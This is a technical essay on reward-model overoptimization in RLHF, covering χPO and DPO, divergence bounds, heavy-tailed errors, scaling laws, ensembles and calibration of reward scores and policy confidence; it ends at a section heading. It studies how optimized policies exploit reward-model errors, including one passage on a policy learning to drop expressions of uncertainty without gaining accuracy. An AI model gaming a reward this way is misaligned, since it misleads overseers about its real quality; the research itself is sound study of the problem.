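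One experiment compared χPO and DPO by using each to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging how often the summaries beat a baseline. At β = 0.05, a common setting, one pass through the data gave win rates of 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, which is no real difference. After four passes, χPO had fallen to 48.0% and DPO to 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed above 50%. The best final policies from the two methods were about equally good, so χPO's stronger penalty mainly made the result less sensitive to poor settings. This is partly because, at the same β, the χPO policy stayed much closer to the reference policy.

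### Low error on test data, bad policy

The same problem affects errors in the reward model. A reward model whose scores are wrong by only 0.01 points on average over the reference policy's responses can still score a rare response far too high. If the whole error falls on a response that the reference policy gives 0.2% of the time, that response's score is 5 points too high. At β = 1, and with all other scores equal, the optimized policy gives it 23% of the time. If the reference policy gives the response only 0.1% of the time, its score can be 10 points too high with the same average error, and the optimized policy then gives it 96% of the time.

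The rarer response does more damage because halving its probability halves its starting odds but doubles the excess score it can have for the same average error, and its final odds grow exponentially with that excess. So no fixed level of average error, however low, guarantees a good policy for every reference policy. If every response has at least some minimum probability, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, because the error on any single response is at most the average divided by that minimum. But a particular paragraph of text can be so improbable that no realistic test could establish an average error that low.

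The chi-squared divergence again gives a usable limit on how much accuracy a reward model can lose when responses come from a new policy instead of the reference policy, as Huang and colleagues prove. In the simplest form of their bound, the average error in the score difference between a new-policy response and a reference response is at most √(1 + 2χ²) times the root-mean-square error for two reference responses. At χ² = 12, an error of 0.1 can grow to at most 0.5.

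In practice, the data may not reveal that anything is wrong. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt and four possible answers. To put numbers on their example, suppose the training set has 1,000 comparisons. A safe answer, worth 0.5, makes up half of the reference policy's responses. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, make up 0.05% each. The fourth answer, also worth 0, makes up the rest. There is a 13.5% chance that neither rare answer appears in any comparison. In that case, a reward model that swaps their values fits the data exactly as well as the correct one.

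If training happens to produce the swapped version, the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time and the safe answer 4%, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. With χPO's penalty and the same β, the policy gives the safe answer 99% of the time. A larger β would also work here, since the KL-regularized policy gives the safe answer 94% of the time at β = 0.15. Huang and colleagues therefore add a more elaborate construction in which DPO does badly at every β.

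More data would eventually include the rare answers, but even unlimited data doesn't solve the problem if the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such a model can't be accurate everywhere, and fitting it to the reference policy's responses makes it most accurate where those responses are common. Once the policy has moved, a different fit would be better. Similarly, the straight line that best fits one stretch of a curve is usually wrong for the next, however many points it was fitted to.

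Their remedy is to refit the reward model during training, weighting each of the original comparisons by the product of its two responses' density ratios. This needs no new labels, and they report better results than standard PPO and DPO on summarization and chatbot tasks. But their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the correction becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the reference. It also can't provide information about kinds of responses that no annotator compared.

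Lamparth and colleagues prove a related limit on audits. When developers edit a reward model to remove a bias, the edit might succeed, shift the bias to another feature, or lower the true reward. All three outcomes can look identical in any score computed only on the audit distribution, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the audit. Measuring several features on responses from the optimized policy does distinguish the outcomes.

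### How the tail of the errors matters

A limit on KL divergence can still control the reward model's average error if extreme errors are rare enough. Let X be the error, the amount by which the score exceeds the true reward, and suppose that it averages zero under the reference policy. For any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

(average of X under the new policy) ≤ KL/t + (1/t) · log(average of exp(tX) under the reference policy).

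If X is Gaussian with standard deviation s under the reference policy, the right-hand side is KL/t + ts²/2. Its minimum over t is s√(2·KL), so the average error can be at most that large. With s = 0.5, the limit is 1 point at a KL divergence of 2 nats and 2 points at 8 nats.

A heavy-tailed error is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. For such an error, the average of exp(tX) is infinite for every positive t, so the inequality gives no limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that no limit exists in this case, because for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

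The construction gives slightly more probability to responses with extremely high scores. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. Raising that frequency to one in 500 increases the average error by 3 points and adds only 0.027 nats to the KL divergence from the reference. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in 500,000 increases the average by the same amount and adds less than 0.00006 nats. Nearly all responses are unchanged, so the average score rises but the true reward barely improves. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 to one in 500 would add 2 nats.

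The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think a policy trained with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to end up with both a high score and a high KL divergence, possibly with some real improvement. They consider the danger greater when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hit a target. A bounded reward rules out the construction.

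The tested reward models seem to have light tails. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to Gaussian. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and found that using the best one in 1% of responses would move the policy 13 nats from the reference and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. A stronger search might find sequences with higher scores. Light-tailed scores also don't strictly prove that the errors have light tails, because heavy tails in the error and in the true reward could cancel, though that would be an unusual coincidence.

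Concluding that today's reward models are safe to optimize under a KL penalty requires assuming that their error X is independent of the true reward V, as well as light-tailed. Under both assumptions, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty eventually raises the average true reward without limit, provided V has no upper bound. The result holds because the density ratio is proportional to exp((V + X)/β), which splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, optimization shifts V exactly as if the reward model made no errors.

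Without independence, the conclusion can fail even for Gaussian errors that average zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. Scores are more spread out within that band, so almost all the very high ones come from mediocre responses with large errors. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore makes the average true reward level off. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because a higher V within the band still makes a high score easier to reach, but the average stops growing in either case.

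### Measurements of overoptimization

Experiments that track true reward during optimization need a measure of it that is practical to compute thousands of times. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

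The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d = √KL, and with the gold score set to zero at the reference policy, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning with PPO: d(a − b·log d).

Here a describes the initial gain and b describes how strong overoptimization is. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). Halving b doubles the peak gold score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. They then checked it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats from the reference policy, and it predicted the gold score well.

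Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. In the PPO runs, a hardly depended on the reward model's size, while b fell steadily as the model grew. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and the effect of data didn't fit a simple formula. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

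Two results from Gao and colleagues count against using KL divergence as a general safety margin. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't carry over to the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO also didn't improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

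Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors were independent Gaussian noise, and the true reward were also Gaussian, the true reward would keep rising with the reward model's score, only more slowly than that score suggests. The fall in the gold score must therefore have another cause. They mostly blame responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

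Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a summarization task with DPO and two similar methods. Win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Larger models were less affected, and so was IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

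The PPO curve from 2022 and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, both fitted these win rates well, so the general rise and fall seems better established than the exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues also treated each trained policy's density ratios as a reward and checked how accurately this reward ranked pairs of responses. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the win rate.

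Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent Gaussian draws, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. A policy can then do no better than pick the best of the compared responses. There are at most 2M of these, and the maximum of that many Gaussian draws grows as √(log M). The limit proportional to √K comes from the same inequality that limits Gaussian errors.

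Tests of the data part of the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A linear function of √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. For the smallest reward model, a linear function of log M fitted about equally well. All the tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed reference policy. It is still unclear whether the law holds for a policy trained by reinforcement learning or for human labels.

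If the law does hold, collecting more data allows only a little more optimization. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, where M is the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a typical prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.1%, that is about 6 nats, and doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats. This budget suits the average reward, but it doesn't protect a constraint on rare events, because a violation rate that starts at 0.1% could reach 91% within 6 nats.

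Their theory predicts a plateau rather than a fall because its reward model gives the exact expected true reward of every response, leaving no error to exploit. Trained reward models do have errors, but collecting fresh labels as the policy moves should keep them smaller. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a PPO run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up.

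### What ensembles can and can't fix

The two reward models in the four-answer example agree on every comparison in the training data. But at β = 0.05, optimizing against either one produces a policy that, 96% of the time, gives the rare answer that model scores highest. In the *R-Align* experiment, policies trained against two reward models of similar benchmark accuracy also diverged.

Developers can use this kind of disagreement without knowing which model is right. If they average the two models' scores in the four-answer example, both rare answers score 0.5, the same as the safe answer, and the policy gives the safe answer 99.8% of the time. Taking the lower of the two scores works even better.

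The benefit depends on the models making different errors. Suppose that each model's error has standard deviation s and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The error of an average of k models then has standard deviation

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

For Gaussian errors, the limit on the optimized policy's average error shrinks by the same factor. With ρ = 0.5, five models lower the limit by 23%, and no number of models can lower it by more than 29%. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. For example, if annotators tended to prefer long answers, every model in the ensemble will probably learn that bias.

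*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) credits two earlier papers with showing that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward-model errors. One of them, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), states in its subtitle that ensembles don't eliminate it.

Miao and colleagues try to detect exploitation with a single reward model, which they train to compress each response into a short representation that keeps only information relevant to human preferences. In tests with 4 language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model tended to lie far from the reference policy's responses in this representation. Miao and colleagues therefore penalize that distance during training, as an alternative to the usual KL penalty. The distance measures movement in features that matter to the reward model, whereas KL divergence counts any change in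 wording. However, if the representation leaves out the feature that makes a response bad, the response won't look unusual and the penalty won't discourage it.

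## Calibration of the reward model's scores

Many reward models grade answers that are either right or wrong, so their scores can serve as probabilities that the answers are correct. If 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct, a developer can use the score to decide which answers to show and which to send for review. The developer needs the scores to be calibrated on the optimized policy's answers, but calibration is normally tested on answers from another source.

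### Unbiased scores and calibrated scores

A reward model's score is *unbiased* if, among responses with the same true reward, the average score equals that reward. For example, responses whose true reward is 2 have an average score of 2. The score is *calibrated* if, among responses with the same score, the average true reward equals that score, so responses that score 2 have an average true reward of 2. Only calibration helps someone who sees the score and wants to know the true reward.

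Suppose the true reward V of a policy's responses follows a standard normal distribution, and the score S is V plus independent standard normal noise. This score is unbiased but not calibrated. The average of V given S is S/2, because on average half of the score is noise. For example, responses that score 2 are worth only 1 on average. Halving every score makes the scores calibrated but biased, because a response worth 2 then scores 1 on average.

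An imperfect score cannot be both unbiased and calibrated. If S is unbiased, the average of S·V equals the average of V², and if S is calibrated, it equals the average of S². If both hold, the average of (S − V)² is zero, so the score makes no errors.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and with 30 it is about 2, according to a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

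In best-of-n the responses usually differ in quality, which reduces the shortfall. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives it as

e · √(1 − λ) · m_n,

where e is the standard deviation of the score's error, λ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality, and m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. In the example above, e = 1 and λ = 1/2. For n = 10, m_n is 1.54, so the selected response scores 2.18 on average but is worth only 1.09.

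Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with the average true value given that estimate, which here means halving the scores. Best-of-10 then picks the same response, but its score now averages 1.09, matching its average true value. The remedy changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. If one response scores 2 with a noise level of 1 and another scores 1.5 with a noise level of 0.5, their average true values are 1 and 1.2, so the response with the lower score is the better pick.

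Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in a related setting in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it did better on a small set of test items. The final instruction's score on those items exceeded its accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In a separate check with 16 items, the best rewrites' measured advantages were too large by 5 points on average, and shrinking them by an estimate of λ reduced the error to 0.6 points. But acceptance rules based on this kind of shrinkage did not produce better instructions over whole runs than keeping whatever scored best.

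Adding test items reduces the noise in those loops. A reward model makes the same error every time it scores a given response, so scoring it again doesn't reduce the error. The noise in the formula is the variation in that error across responses.

### Why calibration within a prompt survives

Now suppose the scores are calibrated on each prompt separately, so that for every prompt, a fraction s of the reference policy's answers that score s are correct.

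Calibration on each prompt survives optimization exactly. At its optimum, KL-regularized optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z(x). If the reward r is the calibrated score, or any function of it, this factor is the same for all answers to the same prompt that have the same score. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers to a prompt score 0.8, and 80 of those are right. If optimization triples their frequency, 300 in 1,000 score 0.8, and 240 of those are right, which is still 80%. Because this holds on every prompt, it also holds over any mixture of prompts.

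Best-of-n also preserves calibration if it breaks ties at random. If it always keeps the shortest of the tied answers, and short answers with that score are right less often, calibration fails. The argument also covers the optimum of χPO and the limiting policies that Vojnovic and Yun derived for GRPO, because in both cases the density ratio on a given prompt depends only on the score.

If the reward model is calibrated within every prompt, overoptimization can't happen at the exact optimum. On each prompt, the policy's accuracy equals its average score at every β, and that score never falls as β shrinks, so accuracy can't fall either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, ranks the question of when optimizing a proxy remains safe among the most important open problems. Calibration within every prompt is one condition that makes it safe,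 but it is very demanding.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. So on some prompts, higher-scoring responses must have been worse on average than lower-scoring ones, and changing the scores without changing their order could not have calibrated them.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A reward model that gives every answer to a prompt the same score, equal to the policy's accuracy on that prompt, is perfectly calibrated, but optimizing against it doesn't change the policy.

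For reward models that predict preferences between two responses, calibration survives optimization only if it holds for each combination of scores. This is stricter than the usual test, which groups pairs by the gap between their scores, because the optimized policy's density ratios depend on both scores in a pair. Suppose that on one prompt, people prefer the better-scoring response 80% of the time when the scores are 0 and 1, and 66% of the time when they are 1 and 2. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the pooled rate for a 1-point gap is 73%, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. At β = 1, pairs drawn from the optimized policy include 7.4 times as many higher-scoring pairs as lower-scoring ones, and the pooled rate drops to 68%.

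### How calibration pooled over prompts fails

Developers rarely have enough labelled answers to check calibration on each prompt separately, so they pool answers to many prompts. Errors that cancel out in the pool may stop cancelling after optimization, as with the assertive and plain answers earlier.

Suppose a hard prompt and an easy prompt are equally common. On the hard prompt, 10% of the reference policy's answers score 0.8, and 40% of those are right. On the easy prompt, 40% of answers score 0.8, and 90% of those are right. All other answers score 0.2, and 20% of them are right. Four in five of the answers that score 0.8 come from the easy prompt, so the share of them that are right across both prompts is (4 × 90% + 40%)/5 = 80%, and the reward model passes the calibration test.

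| Optimization | Hard prompt: answers scoring 0.8 | Easy prompt: answers scoring 0.8 | Share of answers scoring 0.8 that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| best-of-4 | 34% | 87% | 76% |
| best-of-16 | 81% | 99.97% | 68% |
| KL optimum, β = 0.2 | 69% | 93% | 69% |
| limit of strong optimization | 100% | 100% | 65% |

High scores start at 40% on the easy prompt, so they can become at most 2.5 times as common there, but on the hard prompt they can become ten times as common. Optimization therefore raises the share of hard-prompt answers among those scored 0.8, and the score overstates how often these answers are right. The policy's accuracy rises from 35% to 65%, but its average score rises from 35% to 80%, so a third of the 45-point gain in score doesn't correspond to a gain in accuracy.

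One reason to expect overconfidence on hard prompts is that the policy gives more wrong answers to them, so a larger share of the high scores go to wrong answers. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on every prompt. On an easy prompt, where 70% of the policy's answers are right, 95% of the high-scoring answers are right. On a hard prompt, where 10% of its answers are right, only 47% of the high-scoring answers are. High scores are also rarer on the hard prompt, so optimization can increase their frequency more.

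Both ingredients of the failure occur in practice. One is that the same score is unusual on some prompts and ordinary on others. *InfAlign* (2024) plots scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, using a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, and finds that the relationship varies from prompt to prompt. (It calls this miscalibration, but in its sense a score is calibrated when it equals the response's rank among responses to the prompt, which implies nothing about correctness.)

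The other factor is that the same score can correspond to different accuracy for different groups of answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions. Among answers that a predictor gave a 70–80% chance of being right, its average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so it looked well calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the predictor's confidence was about 76% in both groups.

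Those figures imply that about 39% of the answers were of the first kind. If training raised that share to 60%, only 66% of the answers would be right at the same stated confidence.

### When training changes the mix within a score level

The within-prompt proof requires that optimization treat equally scored answers equally, but a trained network may not do so. Suppose half the answers that score 0.8 on a prompt are careful derivations, of which 95% are right, and half are bare assertions, of which 65% are right. The exact optimum keeps the two kinds equally common. But if the network has learned on other prompts to assert answers without deriving them, it might produce four assertions for every derivation among the answers that score 0.8 on this prompt. Then only 71% of those answers are right, even though the reward model was calibrated on this prompt.

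Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment produced a shift of this general kind, since the habit of copying hints spread from prompts where it increased the reward to prompts where it didn't. Any other term in the training objective can have a similar effect. If the developer subtracts a penalty for length, short answers become more common relative to long ones with the same score. Sampling at a temperature below 1, which favours tokens that already have high probability under the policy, makes common answers more common regardless of their scores.

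Loss of variety in the policy's answers need not ruin calibration over the whole set of prompts. Suppose training reduces the answers that score 0.8 on each prompt to one. If each answer's chance of remaining equals its original share, the remaining answer is right on 80% of prompts, and the score stays calibrated over the whole set. The score is now wrong on each individual prompt, however, because the one remaining answer is either right or wrong. If the most common answer always remains, calibration over the whole set depends on whether common answers are right more often than rare ones with the same score.

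*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of learned verifiers for robots, is more pessimistic. It says that training moves the policy towards the region where the verifier is wrong, so the verifier's original calibration stops holding and a correction made once fails after the next round. This is too strong as a general rule, because optimization favours high scores and finds errors only to the extent that high scores contain them. High scores often will contain errors, though, if calibration is pooled over many prompts or the network doesn't respect score levels.

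### Multicalibration

A stronger kind of calibration, *multicalibration*, can cover many possible changes in the policy at once. Researchers on algorithmic fairness introduced it in 2018 to protect groups of people from errors that cancel in the overall average. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) explains that it requires calibration at each score level within every group in a chosen collection, where groups may overlap. The standard algorithm repeatedly finds a group and score level where the predictions are off and corrects them. Each round reduces the mean squared error, and the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds.

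Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, noticed that the same condition protects predictions when the population changes. They use weighting functions in place of groups. Let X be a prompt and response, let Y be 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, and let p(X) be the score. For every function c in a chosen class, they require that

|average of c(X) · (Y − p(X))| ≤ α

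on the original data. (This is the weaker variant called multiaccuracy, because it doesn't separate score levels.)

When the policy changes, with density ratio w, the new policy's accuracy minus its average score equals the reference policy's average of w · (Y − p). If w is in the class, the requirement bounds this gap by α. If it isn't, the gap is at most α plus the reference policy's average of |w − c|, for any c in the class, because |Y − p| is at most 1. One reward model can therefore give the right average score, to within α, for every policy whose density ratio is in the class, without any data from those policies. Kim and colleagues call this universal adaptability, and state it as a comparison with the standard method of reweighting the original data separately for each new population.

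The average score can be accurate even when the scores at individual levels are not. To bound the error at a given level, the class must also contain each function multiplied by an indicator that is 1 at that level and 0 elsewhere. The error in the level's rate is then at most α divided by the share of the new policy's answers at that level. With α = 0.01 and a fifth of the answers at that level, the rate is within 5 percentage points of the score. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a more general theorem, in which multicalibration itself carries over to the new population.

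The theory assumes that the relationship between X and Y doesn't change. In medicine this is a strong assumption, since two patients with identical records can differ in ways that matter. It is much easier to accept for language models, because X contains the entire response, and a given answer to a given question is equally correct whichever policy writes it.

For the KL-regularized optimum, the class can be small. The density ratio exp(s/β)/Z(x) depends on the prompt only through Z(x), so scores only need to be calibrated among prompts with the same Z(x). In the two-prompt example, the reference policy's average score is 0.26 on the hard prompt and 0.44 on the easy one. A developer who sorted prompts by average score and checked calibration within each band would find the problem without knowing which prompts were hard.

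The correction would change a score of 0.8 to 0.4 on the hard prompt and to 0.9 on the easy one. Best-of-n would choose the same answers as before, but their scores would now be right. At the KL optimum with β = 0.2, the share of answers on the hard prompt that had scored 0.8 would rise to only 23%, rather than 69%, because the reward model no longer overstates how much better they are.

The guarantee depends on choosing the right class. *HappyMap* (2023), which extends the method to other prediction problems, restates the condition for a good estimate as the true ratio lying in the class. Kim and colleagues tested cases where it does and cases where it doesn't. In one test, they used data from one US health survey to predict deaths within 15 years among the healthier participants of another. Carrying over the average gave an error of 10.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for an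 ordinary machine-learning predictor and 0.5 for a multicalibrated version. In another test, they simulated increasingly extreme changes in who was surveyed about voting. A predictor multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the change, but had considerable errors when a logistic regression had.

Unlike a survey researcher, a developer can compute the density ratio of any response from the two policies' probabilities. The developer can therefore reweight labelled answers to estimate calibration under the new policy, much as Ackermann and colleagues reweight comparisons. But at a chi-squared divergence of 12, 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 40. Multicalibration is limited by the same shortage of data, because a class with large density ratios requires accuracy on answers that are rare in the labelled data.

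Existing applications mostly concern judges, language models prompted to compare or grade answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) multicalibrates a judge's confidence on five sets of human preferences. It represents each comparison by the difference between numerical encodings of the two answers, and the algorithm finds groups where the confidence is miscalibrated. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for groups defined by the order of the answers, 60% for relative length, and 46% for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Adding which answer was longer as an input to the algorithm cut the remaining error for length groups by about a third.

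These results suggest that a correction for length might survive a policy that starts writing longer answers. But the bound in the same work weakens as a group gets rarer, and optimization can make a rare group common. *CHARM* (2025) offers evidence on what happens when different models write the answers. It corrects a reward model that overvalues certain models' answers, using public ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. A correction based on two models also improved agreement with human preferences on answers from models it hadn't used. This is an easier test because those models weren't trained to score well on the corrected reward, as a policy would be.

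Fedorova and colleagues add groups based on features of the written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty. This reduced the predictor's squared error by 4.5–15% compared with groups based on topic alone. They deliberately never use the scores as a reward, and they point out that the model therefore has no incentive to manipulate its reasoning. If the scores were used as a reward, a policy could learn to stop expressing uncertainty without becoming more accurate.

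### A calibrated judge used for training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy against calibrated scores and checked the scores' calibration on the policy's own answers. They say nobody had measured this during reinforcement learning before. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge, and each training run used a single random seed.

FuturixAI's judge has 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the reference answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted its log-odds with a scale and a shift, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze the judge. They used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so the size of the gaps between scores still affected training. A second run used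 a comparison judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same prompt and calibration labels. This softmax judge took its probability from the model's next-token predictions, whereas FuturixAI's judge has a specially trained output layer.

On the 1,024 answers used for calibration, the expected calibration error was 0.048 for FuturixAI's judge and 0.062 for the softmax judge. On the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in each run, the errors rose to 0.074 and 0.141. Testing only on the fixed data would therefore have understated the difference between the judges, which grew from 0.014 to 0.067.

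FuturixAI's judge underestimated the accuracy of the policy's answers by 4 to 6 percentage points throughout the run, with no trend. This suggests that most of the error came from switching to a different model and different problems, not from optimization. Calibration survived this amount of training, but the run was short, and the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose only from 72.2% to 76.8%. The policy trained with the softmax judge reached 75.5%. That difference is within the noise, so the experiment doesn't establish that better calibration produces a better policy.

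The judge was less well calibrated in a separate 50-step run on the 1,758 training problems that the policy usually failed. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but 17% were right. The reward in this run also included partial credit for correct steps, so the within-prompt proof wouldn't have applied to the probability alone. But the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, which again suggests that the overestimate came from the choice of problems, not the training.

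This is the same failure as in the two-prompt example, except that the share of hard-prompt answers among the high scores rose because the developers selected hard problems, not because of optimization. In both cases, a calibration that was right for one mixture of difficulties was wrong for another.

The direction of the errors fits this explanation. In the calibration data, 36% of the answers were right. If the scores were calibrated on that data and the judge told right from wrong equally well everywhere, answers scored 0.8 would be right only about 59% of the time on problems where 17% of all answers are right. On problems where more than 36% are right, the same score would be too low. Before training, the policy already got 45% right on the hardest level of MATH500, so a change in difficulty would also produce the slight underconfidence seen on the full set of problems.

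The figures for the full run may therefore hide errors that cancel. Hard problems made up 31% of its training set. If the judge overestimated accuracy on them by 11 points, as it did in the separate run, it must have underestimated accuracy on the others by about 12 points to give an average error of −5. Sorting the problems by the policy's average score, as the two-prompt example suggests, would be an easy way to check this.

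Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. When they tried this on code, the adjustment fitted to mathematics left an error of 0.142, and 100 new labels reduced it to 0.090. But the judge reads code without running it, so it can't detect a bug that only a hidden test would expose. Recalibration can lower its confidence in such code but can't help it identify the programs that work.

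## Calibration of the policy's own confidence

People who use a language model don't usually see the reward model's scores, so they have to use the policy's own confidence to decide how far to trust an answer. There are several ways to measure this confidence. *Token confidence* is the probability the policy gives to the words of its answer. *Stated confidence* is what the policy writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". *Sampling confidence* is the share of repeated attempts at a question that end in the same answer.

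A model's sampling confidence, token confidence and stated confidence can differ a lot. Suppose a policy writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 7 of 10 attempts at a question end in answer A. Its sampling confidence in A is 70%. But in each of those 7 attempts, the policy has already reached A in its reasoning by the time it writes its answer, so its token confidence is close to 100%. Its stated confidence might be 90%. If the policy is right on 70% of questions like this one, only its sampling confidence is calibrated.

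### Counting the same knowledge twice

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model usually produces an overconfident policy. Suppose many questions each have two one-word answers to choose from, and the reference policy gives one a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The more likely answer is right on 70% of the questions, so the reference policy is calibrated. The reward model scores the two answers 0.7 and 0.3, so it is calibrated too.

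At β = 0.1, the log-odds of the more likely answer rise from 0.85 to 0.85 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.85, which is a probability of 99%. That answer is still right on only 70% of the questions. The reward model is still calibrated, but the policy's confidence, whether measured from token probabilities or by sampling, is 29 points too high.

This overconfidence comes with higher accuracy. A policy that samples its answers 70/30 is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while the optimized policy is right almost 70% of the time. A policy is most accurate when it always gives the more likely answer, but its sampling confidence is calibrated only if it gives the other answer 30% of the time.

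Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for the optimum as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of new evidence, and the optimized policy is the posterior. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that calibration makes the training objective "a principled Bayesian update", but it doesn't in the example above. The reward model there adds no information to the reference policy's, so a Bayesian would stay at 70%. Training instead treats the 0.4-point gap as new evidence that favours one answer by e⁴, or 55 to 1. Agnihotri and Kapoor used β = 0.001, which would make the same gap count as e⁴⁰⁰ to 1, although their short run ended far from that optimum.

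*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that the update is correct only if r/β is a log likelihood. Suppose the likelier answer has a probability of 70% and passes a separate check, which 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones pass. Bayes' rule multiplies its odds by 4.5, which raises its probability to 91%. A reward gap of β · log 4.5, or only 0.15 at β = 0.1, produces the same increase.

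More generally, suppose a reward model has a calibrated probability p(y) for each answer, based on everything that it and the reference policy know. The optimized policy ends up with the same probabilities only if

r(x, y) = β · log(p(y)/π_ref(y)),

plus any constant for the prompt. Dividing by π_ref(y) removes what the reference policy already knew. If p equals π_ref, the reward is zero for every answer and training changes nothing. If a developer leaves out the division and uses β · log p(y), the shared knowledge still counts twice, and 70% becomes 84%.

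### Rewards for honest stated confidence

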